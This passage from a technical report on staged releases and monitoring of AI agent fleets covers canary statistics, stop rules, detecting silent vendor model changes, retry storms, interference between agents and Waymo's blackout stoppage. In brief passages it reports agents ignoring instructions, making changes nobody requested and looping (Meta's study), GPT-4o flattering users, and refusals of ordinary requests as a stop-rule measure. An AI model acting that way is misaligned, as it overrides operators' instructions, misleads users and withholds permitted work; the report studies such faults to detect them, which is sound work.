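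Averaging made the routing fault especially hard to see. Suppose that Sonnet 4 succeeded at 80 percent of tasks on the right servers and 60 percent on the wrong ones (both numbers are invented). With 0.8 percent of requests affected, the overall success rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points. An evaluation with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would need more than 750,000 runs before the change and as many after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop. Comparing the two kinds of server would take about 60 runs on each. A canary for the 5 August change could therefore have shown the fault with few runs, but only if someone had thought to separate the results by server.

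The later jump to 16 percent came from an ordinary load-balancing change, which Anthropic did not at first connect with the spike in complaints. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken servers, and said it would run them continuously in production. Running them continuously suits the problem better than checking only at each release, because the change that caused most of the damage did not look like one that could affect quality.

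### What each measure sees and misses

An outcome measure records whether the agent achieved what the user wanted, such as whether the furniture retailer's customer got the correct refund. It is closest to what the operator cares about, but the correct outcome may be unclear or take weeks to emerge. A single overall score also hides trade-offs. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes separate tests for each area of risk, such as formatting or safety limits. In exploratory trials on several model versions, these tests showed declines that were not visible in the overall scores.

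Trajectory measures track the agent's steps, including which tools it calls, how often it retries or refuses, and how much it spends. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) defines several. "Consecutive repeated failures" counts how often an agent repeats the same failed action in a row. The "unproductive tail" is the number of tool calls after the last useful step, which for a programming agent means a successful edit or a passing test. If an agent edits a file, passes a test, reads one more file and submits its work, the tail is one call long.

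At Meta, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, used a language model to look for misbehaviour in about 43,000 trajectories from the company's programming agents, and found some in 29 percent. They also compared two models in production:

| Misbehaviour | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Made changes nobody requested | 6.6% | 5.2% |
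| Got stuck in a loop | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Repeatedly failed to use a tool | 11.0% | 11.1% |

An operator that added these up would conclude that Opus was simply better, although it got stuck in loops about 65 percent more often. If engineers chose the model themselves, some of the difference may come from the tasks they gave it. Nanda and colleagues then changed the harness by adding a system that detects misbehaviour and sends the agent a correction. They tested it on half of live traffic for 15 days, and it significantly reduced tool failures, tokens (the units of text a model processes) per session and interventions by engineers. Trajectory measures can therefore detect the effect of a harness change in real use.

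They are also good triggers for stopping the canary. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, suggests rolling a canary back after an alert about leaked data or an abnormal pattern of tool calls. But an agent can still flatter the user or give a confident wrong answer after a normal trajectory. An abnormal pattern may also be an improvement, such as when the new version needs half as many calls.

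A statistical test can compare the outputs of two versions without a person judging each one. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, calculates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. For 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. To reduce the cost, Bhardwaj converts each trajectory into a "fingerprint", a short list of numbers describing features such as tool use and the structure of the output. In the experiments, fingerprints revealed a change 86 percent of the time, while pass-or-fail results never did. The 7,605 trials cost $227, or 3 cents each, so the tasks were much simpler than those in the cost estimate. A different fingerprint shows only that behaviour has changed, so somebody still has to decide whether it is worse.

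The test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) lets the operator set how large a change to tolerate. It detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with hundreds of prompts. It checks only the quality the operator chooses to score, so it would have caught GPT-4o's flattery only if someone had scored flattery.

People can notice problems that nobody has defined. Expert testers noticed such problems in GPT-4o, and users noticed them during Anthropic's serving faults and again in Claude Code in 2026. But experts can read only a tiny sample, and user reports arrive late and mixed with routine complaints. Huo and colleagues recommend linking every report to the trajectory that caused it. During a canary, the operator should also record which version the user had, so that it can compare complaint rates. Reviewers are more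 useful if they read conversations from both versions without knowing which is which, so that their expectations of the new version don't bias their judgments.

### False alarms and the stop rule

Each extra measure adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the retailer tracks 20 measures, each with a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. If the measures vary independently, 64 percent of harmless releases (1 − 0.95²⁰) would set off at least one alarm, and the staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. In practice, the figure is somewhat lower because retries, cost and waiting time tend to rise together.

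The simplest correction divides the 5 percent among the measures, leaving 0.25 percent for each. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5 percent, but each measure needs about 2.2 times as many sessions to keep the same chance of detecting a real fault. A better plan is to stop the release only for alarms on a few measures and to investigate alarms on the others.

Operators also want to stop a bad canary early, so they need to check it continually. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a test that stays valid however often they check. The operator assigns users at random to the old or new version, counts events such as errors and successful sign-ins, and can end the canary as soon as there is enough evidence.

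Before the release, the operator should write down which results will stop it. Otherwise people who want to launch can explain away a bad result, or let a good one outweigh a warning, as OpenAI did. A rule for the retailer's new system prompt might look like this, with illustrative limits:

| Measure | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to the wrong person or above $200 | One case | Stop at once |
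| Refund spending per 1,000 conversations | 20% above or below control | Stop |
| Same tool call fails three times in a row | Twice the control rate | Stop |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | 20% above control | Stop |
| Customer rating | Clear change in either direction | Read 200 conversations before continuing |
| Blind review by experienced staff | Two of five reviewers object | Stop |

The retailer can apply the first limit without statistics, but it has to set a minimum number of sessions for the 20 percent limits, because chance alone can produce a difference that large in a small canary. The rule flags a sudden rise in ratings because customers would rate an agent highly if it refunded everything. The retailer would see that fault in its refund spending.

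The rule should also cover an unclear result. Bhardwaj's tests can return "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive", and an operator could respond to an inconclusive result by extending the canary. Lonkar suggests sorting changes into risk tiers beforehand. The tier would determine the canary's scope and length, who must approve the change and who may roll it back. For example, a new wording would be low risk, and a change to financial permissions would be high risk. Operators can misjudge these risks. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, but afterwards concluded that no launch is small.

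### Detecting a change behind the interface

A vendor may change a rented model while the retailer is running its own canary. If the canary and the control both get the change, the comparison is still fair, but the previous week's test results no longer apply to either version. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have given little formal attention to model canaries when conditions change during the comparison.

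The cheapest way to notice such a change is to track log probabilities, which some APIs return to show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" every hour and requests one token in reply. The log probabilities fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, so the method compares averages over many requests. It cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 and $332 for two older methods, and could detect a single step of further training.

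Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each a particular model from a particular provider) and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They could not confirm the changes with the providers, because two replied that they could not share details and two others did not answer.

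Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a test that detects changes to a model using only the text of its answers. They avoided log probabilities because only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them. The operator first finds a few prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to its weights is enough to break the tie. The operator records the answers and later checks whether one of them has disappeared.

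In a benchmark of small, deliberate changes, this method scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, at a cost of $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at a similar cost. The researchers then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for one Mistral model had started going to an entirely different model. The method doesn't work everywhere, since only 78 percent of 131 endpoints had a suitable prompt.

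If the operator can run the authentic model on its own computers, it can compare the vendor's answers with those from its own copy. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, using queries that a dishonest vendor would find hard to recognise as a test. Their method detects compressed, retrained and substituted models.

All these tests work best when a change affects every request. An hourly probe of Sonnet 4 in early August 2025 would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, too rarely to shift an average. The tests also don't show whether a change is harmful or what caused it. But they are cheap enough to run all the time, and an alarm is a good reason for the operator to pause its own rollout and repeat its more expensive evaluations.

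## Failures that appear only when many agents have the change

A staged release can miss a fault for three reasons, each with a different remedy. One is that the fault is rare. A rare fault affects a small fraction of sessions regardless of what the other agents are doing, so a larger or longer canary will eventually find it.

Running more sessions doesn't reveal a latent fault, like the one in CrowdStrike's sensor, unless one of them contains the trigger. Many latent faults are in settings for emergencies, such as backup and failover, which a system doesn't normally use. *Early detection of configuration errors to reduce failure damage* (2016) attributes 75 percent of the high-severity configuration errors at one large storage company to latent errors.

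The rate of a population-scale failure depends on the adoption share f, the fraction of the fleet that has the change. The rate may be zero when f is 1 percent and very high when f is 50 percent. Running a canary at 1 percent for a year gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate at that share, but doesn't show the rate at higher shares.

### A service that fails at 40 percent

Suppose a million agents each send one request a minute to a shared service that can handle 1.2 million. An update makes the agents check their work more often, which raises the rate to 1.5 requests a minute. The total load, in millions of requests a minute, is then

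(1 − f) × 1 + f × 1.5 = 1 + 0.5f

and it reaches 1.2 when f is 0.4.

| Share of fleet with the update | Load (millions a minute) | Load as share of capacity | Requests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 83% | None |
| 1% | 1.005 | 84% | None |
| 5% | 1.025 | 85% | None |
| 25% | 1.125 | 94% | None |
| 50% | 1.250 | 104% | 4% |
| 100% | 1.500 | 125% | 20% |

An operator that watches only errors sees none in the first three rings and then an outage. Comparing the two versions doesn't help even when 50 percent of agents have the update, because the service rejects requests from old and new agents alike. The new version has worsened results for the control group, the agents still on the old version, an effect known as interference.

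The operator can predict the overload well before it happens. In the first ring, 10,000 agents send 15,000 requests a minute instead of 10,000, which the operator can see almost at once. Multiplying the new rate per agent by the size of the fleet gives 1.5 million requests a minute, well above capacity. The operator has to measure the rate per agent because the service's total load rises by only 0.5 percent in the first ring, and ordinary variation would hide that.

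This forecast also requires a list of the services that the agents share and the capacity of each. Some of these services belong to other companies, like the payments company that runs the furniture retailer's refund tool. The time of day matters too. If traffic at the busiest hour is 15 percent above the average, the service fails when about 9 percent of the fleet has the update. A 25 percent ring released on a quiet evening would work well until the next day's peak.

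An update can increase the load on a shared service without making the agents any busier. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle only 300 requests a second but supports 3,000 because a cache answers 90 percent of them. If an update made agents bypass the cache, even a database that could handle 600 requests a second would fail under the same traffic once about 11 percent of the fleet had the update. The caching bug in Claude Code had a similar effect on individual sessions, although Anthropic did not report an overload.

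### Overload that outlasts its cause

Going back to the old version may not end such an outage. Suppose the service queues excess requests, and an agent that gets no answer before a timeout sends its request again, up to three times. Once the wait in the queue is longer than the timeout, the service spends its time answering requests that the agents have already abandoned, and every request arrives four times. If the operator returns the whole fleet to the old version, the load is still 4 million requests a minute, more than three times the capacity. The operator would have to hold back more than 70 percent of the agents' original requests to let the queue empty.

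In a metastable failure, a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own behaviour keeps it there after the shock has passed. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) introduced a common framework for these failures, which engineers had previously called names such as "retry storm" and "death spiral".

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Its client waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it was still overloaded when the simulation ended half an hour later.

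A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, so every request times out and the client sends it again. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so answers arrive in time. The larger queue looks safer, and both would pass a test at normal load. Isaacs and colleagues then reproduced the failure with a dummy service on real cloud infrastructure, where retries made up a larger share of requests than in the simulation.

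These failures are a regular part of serious outages. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one case from inside Twitter. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages over a decade were among them. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and about 45 percent of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or latent bugs, including faulty releases of code and configuration. The reports varied in detail, so the researchers had to use judgement and marked several cases as only plausible. Companies rarely report shocks that their systems get through without trouble, so the count can't show how often that happens.

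Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that overload is a symptom of how the parts of a system interact. Each part responds sensibly to a shock, but its response disrupts another part. In a retry storm, for example, it is reasonable for the client to try again and for the server to answer every request it receives. The researchers also studied an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers repeatedly rose and fell. An alarm for slow responses might have missed these swings, and testing each part alone would not have revealed the fault.

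Their model of a retry storm suggests two remedies. Clients can wait longer after each failed attempt, or the server can handle new requests before repeated ones. An operator can build the longer waits into its harness, but AI agents may not follow them completely. An agent that receives an error can call the tool again, or try a different tool and move the load there. In Meta's data on its programming agents, the newer of two AI models got stuck in loops more often, so changing the model could alter how a fleet behaves when a service slows down.

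### When the test system is too small

A change can pass testing because the test system is small, as happened before an outage at OpenAI on 11 December 2024. OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of computers managed together by a set of servers called the control plane. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, engineers installed a new monitoring service on every computer to collect better data about the control planes. Each copy sent its cluster's control plane requests that took more work to process in larger clusters.

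If the work needed for each request is proportional to the number of computers in the cluster, the total load grows with the square of that number, because more computers also send more requests. OpenAI has not published the cluster sizes, but a cluster 50 times as large as the test cluster would then have 2,500 times the load. The change worked in a test cluster on 10 December. The next day it overwhelmed the control planes of most of the large clusters, and all of OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT, failed or performed much worse for more than four hours.

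OpenAI had checked how much processing power and memory the new service would use, but not how much load it would put on the control plane. Programs in a cluster need the control plane to look up one another's addresses, but each computer keeps copies of recent addresses. This hid the damage until the copies expired over about 20 minutes and programs began to fail. OpenAI applied the change to all its clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 in the afternoon, and the first alerts came at 3:13.

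A canary on a few computers in every cluster would probably have missed this fault, but a canary on one entire large cluster would have exposed it, provided the engineers waited more than 20 minutes before continuing. Detection depended on the share of computers using the same control plane that had the change, not on the share of all OpenAI's computers, which would have been small in either case.

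By 2015, Facebook was testing configuration changes on entire clusters of servers. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes thousands of engineers changing the site's configuration thousands of times a day. According to a summary of the paper, a typical canary test ran a new configuration first on 20 servers and then on a full cluster of thousands. In each phase, software compared these servers with servers on the old configuration, using measures such as how often users clicked.

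Twenty servers are enough to show that a setting crashes a program, but they can't put a noticeable load on a database that thousands of servers use. The second phase can, because it uses a full cluster. It works less well for a service that all clusters share, since one cluster may be only a small part of that service's load. Facebook's parent company, Meta, later added health checks at the scale of a data centre. Meta's *Limiting the Blast Radius* describes these checks and explains that the company's configuration system reaches every server within seconds, so a bad change can quickly cause trouble worldwide.

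### Tipping points among agents

Agents can also affect one another by copying. Suppose the retailer's agents use their shared notes on past customers as precedents. The old version normally asks for a photograph of damaged furniture before it pays a refund, but it first reads three recent notes, chosen at random, and does whatever at least two of them record. The new version always pays without a photograph.

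Let x be the share of refunds without a photograph. The chance that at least two of three random notes record such a refund is 3x² − 2x³. Once the notes settle down,

x = f + (1 − f)(3x² − 2x³)

If f is small, this equation has a solution with a small x, and the system stops there. When f passes 1/9, or about 11 percent, that solution disappears and only x = 1 remains. Every agent, including those on the old version, then pays without a photograph.

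| Share of fleet with the new version | Old-version refunds without a photograph |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 7.4% |
| 12% | 100% |

Here the early rings give much less warning than in the overload example. An operator that drew a straight line through the results at 1 and 5 percent adoption would expect about 2 percent at 10 percent adoption and 25 percent at full adoption. The best clue is that the old version's behaviour is changing, and faster in each ring. The failure can also take much longer to appear than a short bake time allows. If new notes replace all the old ones in each round, a fleet with 12 percent on the new version needs 26 rounds before more than half of its refunds go without a photograph.

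A rollback wouldn't repair this failure either. Every note would now record a refund without a photograph, and the old version would keep following the notes until someone deleted them. Giving the canary a separate copy of the notes would make the comparison with the control cleaner, but it would hide the effect completely.

The threshold of 11 percent comes from the invented copying rule, and real agents may have a different threshold or none. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list such sudden shifts, which they call phase transitions, among the dangers of agents that adapt to one another. They also warn that small changes to the agents in a network can greatly change how the group behaves. They point out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and they call for testing whole groups.

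There is still very little evidence from language-model agents in ordinary use. The metastable failures and the Facebook canaries concern conventional software, and OpenAI's outage happened in the infrastructure that runs its models. The simulated markets of Ross and colleagues did use language models, but involved no real assets. In those simulations, when information was false, the pricing error grew as the share of AI traders rose. Groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare when Hammond and colleagues wrote their report, but they are quickly becoming more common. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that companies' spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025 and that three providers' models support over 80 percent of deployments. They ask insurers to develop catastrophe models that include failures emerging from many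 agents together.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

The best-documented case in a deployed fleet involves Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but the requests for confirmation came in a burst, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited for an answer.

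Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says not all of these stops happened at dark lights, and some had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a hearing before the city's supervisors, describes "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis". The number of cars may be lower, because the filing counts stops and one car could stop several times.

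The city's account is more critical. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), officials identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. Waymo's hotline, a second shared service, was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

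Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car themselves, while the city found at least four. The city thinks its figures are too low, because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

### Why the smaller power cuts gave no warning

The same rule could work in a small power cut and fail in a large one. According to KQED, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country in March 2026. Suppose, using invented times, that each request takes an operator one minute and that a car in a blackout drives for five minutes between requests. Suppose also that no other city needs help. Each car then needs an operator for one minute in every six, so 70 operators can keep up with 420 cars. With 500 cars, a request takes 2.1 minutes, including the wait for an operator.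 With 800 cars it takes 6.4 minutes, and a car spends more time waiting than driving.

The real delays may have caused further delays, since a waiting car blocks the traffic behind it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith observes that some stalled cars were blocking other Waymo cars. To clear such a jam, operators may have to release particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. Smith also speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

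A power cut set off this failure, and no software update was involved. The confirmation rule had been in use since Waymo's early days, far longer than any bake time, and had passed a few real tests. It resembled a latent fault because it did no harm until a trigger arrived. But the failure also required hundreds of cars to meet dark traffic lights within the same few hours.

The growth of Waymo's fleet was also a change, though not one made through a software release. Waymo said afterwards that it was "refining" the checks "to match our current scale". In the overload example, the service would also fail without any update if the operator added more than 200,000 agents with the old version. An operator that checks capacity only when it releases software would miss this risk.

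Releasing the confirmation rule in rings would not have revealed the problem on an ordinary day. Even in a blackout, a ring with 1 percent of the fleet would have sent too few requests to delay anyone. Waymo also had no recent version to return the fleet to. A useful test would have been to simulate a citywide blackout and compare the number of requests with the number the operators could handle.

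To reduce the number of requests, Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout. Its director of product management explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars there don't need to ask for help at dark lights. Waymo also added an alarm for sudden increases in such requests. Marking regions this way is sensible, but it is another way to change many cars at once, so it belongs in the inventory with its own safeguards. If someone marked a region by mistake, cars there might skip a check they needed.

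### Other stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan at about the same time. Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they couldn't open the doors or were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, as Spooky (2026) reports in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*. Nine days later, the cause was still publicly unknown. A bad update could stop that many cars at once, but so could a failed network or central server. A staged release would have helped only if an update was the cause.

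Waymo had another failure in San Francisco on the evening of the Fourth of July, when its cars sat in holiday traffic until some ran out of charge, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the stranded cars blocked traffic for hours. The trigger was again an outside event that affected many cars at once. Each dead car also worsened the jam for the cars behind it, including any other Waymo cars that were low on charge.

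San Francisco's agencies have asked the state to require emergency plans from driverless car companies, with stricter requirements as a fleet grows. They also want companies to update the plans whenever they add cars or expand their service areas, and to test the plans in exercises with the city.

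## Testing for effects at full adoption

Operators of AI agents can also learn what an update does at full adoption (f = 1) before every agent has it. They can extrapolate from the early rings, update all the agents in one region, simulate the fleet, emulate the fleet's computers on a few machines, or replay old conversations through the new version. Only extrapolation and the regional release put real customers at risk.

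### What a comparison of two versions leaves out

Suppose the agents in a fleet email one another, and an update makes each agent send one extra message an hour. If each extra message prompts half a reply on average, and replies prompt further replies at the same rate, then one extra message becomes 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two messages including the original. The replies come from agents on both the old and the updated version.

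| Share of fleet with the update | Extra messages, new version | Extra messages, old version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 2.0 | | |

The difference between the versions is 1.0 at every share, which is half the effect of a full release. The other half is interference, which reaches canary and control equally and so cancels out when the operator subtracts one from the other.

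In *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Trencséni (2026) simulated the same problem on social networks of up to a billion users who post more when their friends do. The strength of this influence, s, is 0.5 in the email example. Where people had similar numbers of friends, the ordinary comparison showed about 1 − s of the full effect, so half at 0.5 and a tenth at 0.9. Running the test for longer didn't help, because the difference between the groups usually settled within a few rounds, while the full effect was still growing.

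Interference can also make an update look better than it is. If a new version is quicker at booking scarce delivery slots, the canary's customers get more slots and the control's customers get fewer. Both changes add to the update's measured benefit, but a full release creates no new slots.

An ordinary analysis can even miss a change for the worse. *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (Tan, Shirani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two experiments in a confidential service business, with about 7,000 and 4,000 participants. In the larger one, an ordinary analysis found no significant change in the measure that would decide the launch. Two methods that allow for interference found that it got significantly worse. One used records of who had dealt with whom, and the other used only the way results changed over time. In the smaller experiment,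 no method found a significant change in the deciding measure. Tan and colleagues had no data from a full launch to check against, so the best evidence for the two methods is that they agree with each other.

### Extrapolating from the early rings

In the email example, the average number of extra messages across the whole fleet, old and new versions together, rises in a straight line, from 0.2 at 10 percent adoption to 1.0 at 50 percent and 2.0 at 100 percent. An operator can therefore measure this average at several low adoption levels and extend the line to full adoption, without knowing which agents affect which.

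*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) shows when this is valid. It assumes that each participant's result depends on the versions its neighbours have, and that at most β neighbours combine to produce an effect. The expected fleet-wide average is then a polynomial in f of degree β. If each neighbour's influence adds to the others', β is 1 and the polynomial is a straight line. If a feature lets groups of up to five people meet in an online room, β could be 5. A polynomial of degree β needs at least β + 1 readings, including one from before the release. The paper's example is a five-day schedule of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent that LinkedIn might use.

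Suppose the furniture retailer counts incidents across its whole fleet as it releases an update:

| Share of fleet with the update | Incidents per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 1.8 |
| 100% (projected) | 5.0 |

The rate rises by 0.04 for each percentage point of adoption, from 1.0 at zero adoption to 5.0 at full adoption. A retailer that looked only at the 20 percent ring would see a rate of 1.8 and might well accept it.

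The projection is much less certain than the readings. If each reading has a standard error of 0.1, the usual formula for a fitted line gives the projection a standard error of about 0.8 and a 95 percent range of roughly 3.4 to 6.6. Small errors in the readings are magnified because the readings cover only 15 percentage points of adoption and the projection goes 80 points further. Adding a ring at 50 percent would cut the standard error to about 0.2, but by then half the fleet would have the update.

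These figures also assume a straight line. If pairs of agents can cause incidents that neither would cause alone, the retailer has to fit a curve with an f² term. The projection from the same three readings is still 5.0, but its standard error rises to about 19, which is too large for the projection to be useful.

Even with plenty of sessions, the readings may be too inaccurate. A fleet with 10 million sessions a day needs only 20 minutes to collect the roughly 140,000 required for a standard error of 0.1 at these rates. The bigger problem is that the readings come from different days, and ordinary behaviour may change between them. Trencséni found that extrapolation worked well when ordinary behaviour stayed constant but was far off after a small drift. In those simulations the update directly raised posting by 5 percent, so giving it to a tenth of users raises the overall average by only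 0.5 percent. A seasonal change of the same size could double the estimate or wipe it out. An operator with many separate regions can reduce this problem by holding them at different levels of adoption during the same week.

The method also requires the operator to choose who gets the update at random, which rules out rings that start with staff and volunteers.

Extrapolation misses a problem that begins only above the highest adoption level tested. In the example of the overloaded service, a line fitted to the errors at 5, 10 and 20 percent adoption would project no failures at 100 percent. Cortez and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption generally excludes thresholds and saturation.

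No estimator can avoid assumptions of this kind. *Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?* (2025) explains that if any agent's version could affect any other agent in any way, every assignment of versions to agents could have a different outcome, and the operator observes only one. Ten agents over two periods already have 2²⁰ possible assignments, which is more than a million.

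The early rings are more reliable for detecting interference than for measuring it. Trencséni also simulated a feature that people adopt once enough of their friends have it. Below a critical share, the ordinary comparison showed almost the whole effect, but above it the comparison showed almost nothing, because the control group had adopted the feature too. So if the difference between canary and control shrinks as f grows, that is a reason to stop and investigate. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a general statistical test for interference that uses data from successive stages, and LinkedIn uses its methods to screen all its marketplace experiments. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) covers programs that learn from shared data, as the retailer's agents learn from their shared notes. A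 comparison of two such programs can favour the worse one, and changes in overall performance as the share grows help show when to trust the result.

### Giving the update to a whole group

An operator can also reach full adoption within part of the fleet by updating every agent in one region or every agent that works for one customer. If those agents deal mostly with one another, their conditions are close to f = 1 while the rest of the fleet stays on the old version.

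The share of the full effect that a test by groups reveals depends on φ, the share of an agent's contacts that belong to its own group. For networks without highly connected members, Trencséni gives the share revealed as about (1 − s)/(1 − sφ). In the email example, where s is 0.5, the test reveals 50 percent of the effect with no grouping, 67 percent if half of all contacts are inside the group, and 91 percent if nine-tenths are. Like a canary on a full cluster, a test by groups doesn't properly test a service that every region shares.

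Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured the benefit of grouping on Airbnb. They sorted 2.6 million listings into groups of up to 1,000 that guests tended to look at in the same search. In March 2019 they ran two simultaneous experiments comparing higher booking fees with lower ones. In a quarter of the groups, they assigned higher or lower fees to each listing at random. In the other groups, they gave every listing in a group the same treatment.

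When they chose individual listings to receive higher fees, they estimated that the fees reduced bookings by 0.345 per listing. When they chose whole groups of listings, the estimate was 0.277. About 20 percent of the first estimate, give or take 9 percentage points, was therefore due to interference, probably because guests put off by one listing's fee could book a cheaper one nearby, which widened the gap in bookings between the two. If all fees rise, guests don't have that cheaper alternative. The true bias may be larger, because guests also compare listings in different groups.

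Both experiments found that higher fees reduce bookings, so in this case interference changed the size of the estimated effect but not its direction. The participants were people choosing homes. Interference could be much greater among agents that copy one another or exchange thousands of messages an hour.

Testing by group reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Listings in one group resemble one another, as sessions from one customer do, so they provide less information than scattered ones. The grouped experiment on Airbnb had three times as many listings as the ordinary one but was only slightly more precise. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, includes another pair of experiments, on 4.6 million listings, in which Airbnb changed the prices it suggests to hosts.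 The ordinary test found a significant loss of bookings, but the grouped test did not. Interference accounted for an estimated 54 percent of the ordinary result, but the data could not rule out zero. Many hosts ignore suggested prices, which made the effect harder to detect.

An agent operator would usually have far fewer groups than Airbnb's 8,000. If it updated one region, it could compare that region with its own past and with other regions, but it would have only one case. It could confidently detect a collapse but not a 5 percent decline.

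Updating a whole region at once also concentrates the harm from a failure. If the retailer has 20 equal regions, updating one exposes 5 percent of the fleet, the same as an ordinary 5 percent ring. When an update fails in an ordinary ring, 19 of every 20 agents in each region can take over the work, but when it fails across a whole region, customers there have no working agents. A small region where staff can handle the work by hand is therefore a sensible choice, provided its agents interact as much as those elsewhere.

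Some marketplaces test full adoption briefly by switching everyone back and forth between versions at random times. This works badly if the effects of one period carry over into the next. Holtz and colleagues rejected it for Airbnb because guests may take days or weeks to book. Agents that keep notes would also carry effects from one period into the next. Switching a whole fleet at once would also remove the protection of a staged release.

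### Simulating the fleet

In a simulation, the operator can test an update at any level of adoption without affecting customers. It runs copies of its agents in a closed environment with invented customers and tools, gives the new version to 1, 10, 50 and 100 percent of the copies in separate runs, and compares the results.

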